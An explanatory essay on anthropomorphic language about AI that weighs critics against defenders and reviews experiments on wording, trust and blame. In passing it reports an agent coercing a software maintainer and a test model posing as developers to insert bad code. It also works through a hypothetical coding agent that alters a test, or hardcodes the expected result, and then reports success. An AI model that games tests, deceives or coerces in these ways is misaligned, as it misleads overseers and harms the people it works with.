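Bender, a linguist, and Inie, a computing researcher, object when writers credit AI systems with thought ("reasoning", "understand"), present them as the ones who act ("ChatGPT helps the students"), or describe their output as conversation ("told", "lied"). They argue that all three habits encourage misplaced trust and take attention away from the people who build and use the systems. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about programmers who named a piece of code "UNDERSTAND".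 He suggested calling it "G0034" and then seeing whether they could convince anyone that it understood anything. This is still a good exercise because programmers have to argue that the code understands instead of assuming it when they name the code.

For everyday use, Bender and Inie (2026) advise in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* describing what people use a system for and making those people the subject of the sentence. They admit the results can be clunky.

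In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the American privacy group EPIC, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) urge people to treat chatbots as products, because a company can more easily distance itself from harm if the public thinks of its chatbot as an independent being. EPIC has drafted a model law that would make developers liable for harm their chatbots cause. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji give the example of Grok, the chatbot on X. When X briefly suspended Grok's account, users asked Grok why and got inconsistent explanations. Elon Musk, who owns X, then wrote that Grok didn't know. The users had made much the same mistake as Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, who asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real.

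Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the argument to legislation. A law that refers to AI "making" a decision blurs the difference between producing a score and choosing to act on it. Brookings would use "classify", "score" or "rank" for software and reserve "decide" for people and institutions. A law could name the contractor that runs the face-matching software, the developer that trained it, and the threshold for a match, instead of saying that "AI verifies identity". This is the strongest of the arguments because it doesn't depend on how human terms affect readers. Courts and inspectors have to know whom a law binds and how well the software must perform.

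### The case for them

The business professor Ethan Mollick defended human terms on practical grounds in *On the necessity of a sin*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing. He grants that AI systems have no consciousness or emotions and says he uses "thinks" as a metaphor. He argues that people who think of an LLM as ordinary software expect it to do the same thing every time and to be good at whatever computers are good at, and that they tend to leave it to programmers. He thinks managers and teachers often use AI best because they are used to working out where someone has gone wrong and correcting them.

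In Mollick's example, GPT-4 first responded that it couldn't make an animation zooming in on a dog. After some encouragement, it gave him a link to a file that didn't exist. He told it that it hadn't written any code, and it then produced a working animation. Someone who expected ordinary software might have given up at the first refusal. This is one anecdote, though, and Mollick notes that LLMs give different results for the same input, so the encouragement may not be why it worked.

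Mollick also suggests that an obviously fake personality could make AI safer, since people know not to fully trust a stressed-out intern. He concedes that treating AI as a person can lead users to confide in it without realizing they are sharing information with a company.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a more general justification, the intentional stance, which is predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, repeat his example of a chess program. An opponent can guess its next move by assuming that it "wants" to keep its queen safe, which is much easier than tracing what happens in the computer. Taking this stance doesn't require believing that the program is conscious, and only the success of the predictions justifies it.

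Human terms don't always help people see risks, because the intentional stance assumes that a system acts sensibly on its information and goals. If Schwartz had reasoned that ChatGPT wanted to help him win, he would have expected real cases, because invented ones were likely to get him into trouble. Thinking of ChatGPT as a next-word predictor would have served him better. Freire and colleagues accept mental terms as shorthand if the writer makes clear how far the comparison goes.

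Safety researchers often rely on this shorthand. Anthropic (2026) describes an AI agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, "to coerce him into reversing the decision" to reject its code. Newsday reports a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a version of Anthropic's Claude, with its guardrails removed, couldn't solve a problem by normal means. It invented identities, posed as software developers to gain the trust of a project's maintainers, and tried to insert bad code. The institute's staff noticed and stopped the test. They wrote in their incident report that deception had "emerged as a byproduct" of the attempt to finish a difficult task.

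That phrase suggests a limited meaning of "deception": the system gave people false beliefs that would have helped it complete the task. Used this way, the word doesn't imply anything about whether the system feels anything when it deceives. It also warns maintainers to check who is sending them code. A report that the model's output "included inaccurate names" would be more neutral, but it wouldn't give them that warning.

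"Cheating" is more contentious. Leif Weatherby discussed words like it in safety research in a New York Times essay on 1 October 2026. According to Newsday, the institute also used the word in July, when it reported that every new model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji worry that human terms shift attention from present harms to hypothetical ones, but the attack on the maintainer was a present harm, and "coerce" describes it well.

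### A coding agent alters a test

A hypothetical case helps compare the two ways of talking. An online shop has to add 7% sales tax. A test checks that a $100 order comes to $107, but the shop's program returns $100. A developer tells a coding agent, a system that writes and runs code with little supervision, to make the test pass. The agent changes the test to expect $100 and reports that all tests now pass, although the shop still isn't charging tax.

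In the most basic mechanical terms, a model generated text and another program carried it out as edits to a file. This is true of every edit the agent makes, so it is no help in predicting this one. A more useful mechanical description looks at training. Suppose the model earned one point in training whenever the tests passed. Altering a test always earned the point, while an honest repair earned it with probability $p$. A reviewer caught an alteration with probability $q$ and deducted $c$ points. On average, altering the test then paid better than repairing the program if

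$$1 - qc > p$$

This predicts more altered tests on hard tasks, where $p$ is low, and fewer where reviewers are vigilant. It also suggests what to change, and it doesn't mention beliefs or desires.

In intentional terms, the agent wants the test to pass and believes that editing it is the easiest way. This description is most useful for predicting what the agent will do after the developer locks the test file. An agent with that goal will look for another way to pass the test, such as making the program return $107 whenever an order is exactly $100. Someone using the training account can also predict this, but only after thinking of the shortcut and asking whether it would have earned the point. People are good at imagining how someone with a goal gets around an obstacle, so the intentional description helps them predict the shortcut sooner.

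"Cheated" and "deceived" go further, implying that the agent had some grasp of a rule and meant its report to mislead. Such an agent would probably leave the altered test out of its summary, and might behave better when told that someone will review every file. The developer can check both. If the agent openly lists the change, "deceived" was the wrong word, although the tax error is just as serious.

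A human comparison can also accompany a technical explanation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare an LLM to a student guessing in a hard exam, then explain the same errors statistically. Most tests of AI models give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a guess can only help the score. They recommend changing the scoring, and the comparison with students makes it easy to see why that might work.

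The training account draws attention to the company that chose the reward and to the developer who let the agent edit tests and accepted its report, while "the agent cheated" seems to blame the software. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may excuse harm by saying that "the system decided". But mechanical language can hide the people responsible just as well, as in "an error occurred in the test file". And saying that an employee cheated doesn't excuse a manager who failed to check the work. Bender and Inie's advice to make people the subject of the sentence addresses the problem directly. For example, one could write, "The developer released the program without noticing that the coding tool had changed the test."

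### Experiments on wording and trust

Bender and Inie helped run one of the few experiments on whether human terms increase trust, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 954 people online and showed them short pitches for eight pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two legal advice tools. In each pair, they picked one product at random to describe in human terms and described the other without them. Participants said which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, which one they thought would give better output, or both.

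On personal trust, participants chose the product described in human terms 2,544 times and the other one 2,441 times, a share of 51.0%. If each choice is treated as independent, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.510 \times 0.490}{4985}} \approx 0.014$$

so the true share probably lies between 49.6% and 52.4%. The range may be somewhat wider in reality, because each person made several choices, but a large average effect is unlikely. The result for better output was almost identical, at 50.9%.

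Words for thinking, such as "know" and "decide", seemed to help at first. In the first of two studies, participants chose the products described this way 56.5% of the time. When the researchers then used these words for different products, the figure fell to 49.8%. The original products still did well with another kind of human wording, so the earlier result probably had more to do with the products than the wording. Human terms also seemed to help one of the legal tools, JurisDecide, and hurt the other, Judy.

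This result fits poorly with Bender and Inie's claim about misplaced trust, but it doesn't refute it. Participants had to pick one product even if they trusted neither, and some said they had chosen the lesser of two evils. They never used the products, so the experiment couldn't measure whether human terms make people accept wrong answers. The experiment also didn't check whether a short text could change opinions at all. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes such a check in its design, a group that reads articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI.

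### Experiments on wording and blame

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, directly tested whether wording affects blame. They analysed the answers of 122 students who had read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot that recommended a dangerous cold remedy. One version described the chatbot as an agent that "made an error". The other described it as the company's instrument and said the recommendation "was generated". The students then rated how responsible the chatbot, the company and the patients were, on a scale from 1 to 100.

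Petersen and Almor conclude that human terms led students to hold the company less responsible, but the average ratings differ slightly in the opposite direction. Students rated the company's responsibility at 72.1 on average when the chatbot was the agent and 69.3 when it was an instrument, a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. They rated the chatbot's at 49.9 and 49.1, respectively. The conclusion comes from a statistical model that also includes students' reported experience of AI, so its estimate can differ from the simple difference in averages. Petersen and Almor had reason to use such a model because the ratings were unevenly spread. They also found that students with little experience of AI blamed the chatbot more when it was the agent. But the evidence is fragile, and the two versions differ in more than grammar, since only one describes the advice as an error.

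An earlier experiment found clearer effects. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, took up the case of a computer-generated portrait that Christie's had sold for $432,500. Their online participants read about AI art that either sold at auction or broke copyright law. Some read that an artist had used the AI as a tool, others that the AI was itself an artist. The statistics imply about 320 participants, which allows a rough estimate of each effect in standard deviations:

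$$d \approx \frac{2t}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Describing the AI as an artist raised the responsibility people assigned to it ($d \approx 0.29$) and lowered the human artist's ($d \approx 0.38$). It also raised the responsibility of the technologist who created the learning algorithm ($d \approx 0.35$). So responsibility moved away from the person using the system and partly towards the person who built it, which critics of human terms would not expect. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two versions also described the AI as behaving differently, so wording alone may not explain the result.

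Calling an AI system a tool may not stop people from holding it partly responsible. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants assigned some responsibility to an AI assistant even though most later described it as a tool.

### Personas and behaviour

Critics of human terms sometimes cite experiments that change the machine's supposed personality or behaviour as well as the words used to describe it. Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, gave some participants an AI called Tay, presented as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog, and gave others an AI with no such details. Among 163 participants, the persona raised blame of the AI from 2.4 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. Blame of the company didn't fall, and if anything it rose slightly.

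In another study of 101 people, Joo used a different persona and asked participants to divide 100% of the blame among the AI and four human parties. The persona raised the AI's share from 5.8% to 10.2% ($d = 0.35$) and reduced the company's from 29.5% to 23.2% ($d = -0.34$). But any extra blame for the AI had to reduce someone else's share, and both results barely reached significance on a one-sided test, which is less strict than the usual two-sided one.

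An AI system's actions may matter more than how people describe it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varied how much the AI did on its own. In one comparison, average blame for the AI was 49 in one condition and 68 in the other ($d = -0.58$), while average blame for the developer did not differ significantly (78 and 82). People seem willing to blame an AI system and its developer at the same time.

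### What the evidence means for Eliot's warning

The warning attributed to Eliot is against crediting software with understanding or intent. The evidence supports the warning about understanding more than the one about intent. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, who found that people were more likely to take ChatGPT's advice if they credited it with knowledge, memory and reasoning, and slightly less likely if they thought it had feelings. The study doesn't show that these beliefs caused anyone to follow the advice, but it does suggest that users who overestimate a chatbot's competence are at greater risk of acting on a false answer than users who imagine it has an inner life.

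It is unclear whether changing the vocabulary would help users, since Inie and colleagues found that wording had almost no effect on trust. Users would probably learn more if they were told which subjects a chatbot gets wrong.

Eliot's objection to attributing intent to AI is harder to apply to agents that pursue a task over many steps. Suppose a coding agent edits a test so that it passes. A developer who refuses on principle to say that the agent "wants" the test to pass may lock the test file and think the problem is solved. Using the word doesn't require supposing that the agent is conscious, and it gives the developer a reason to look for other shortcuts the agent might take.
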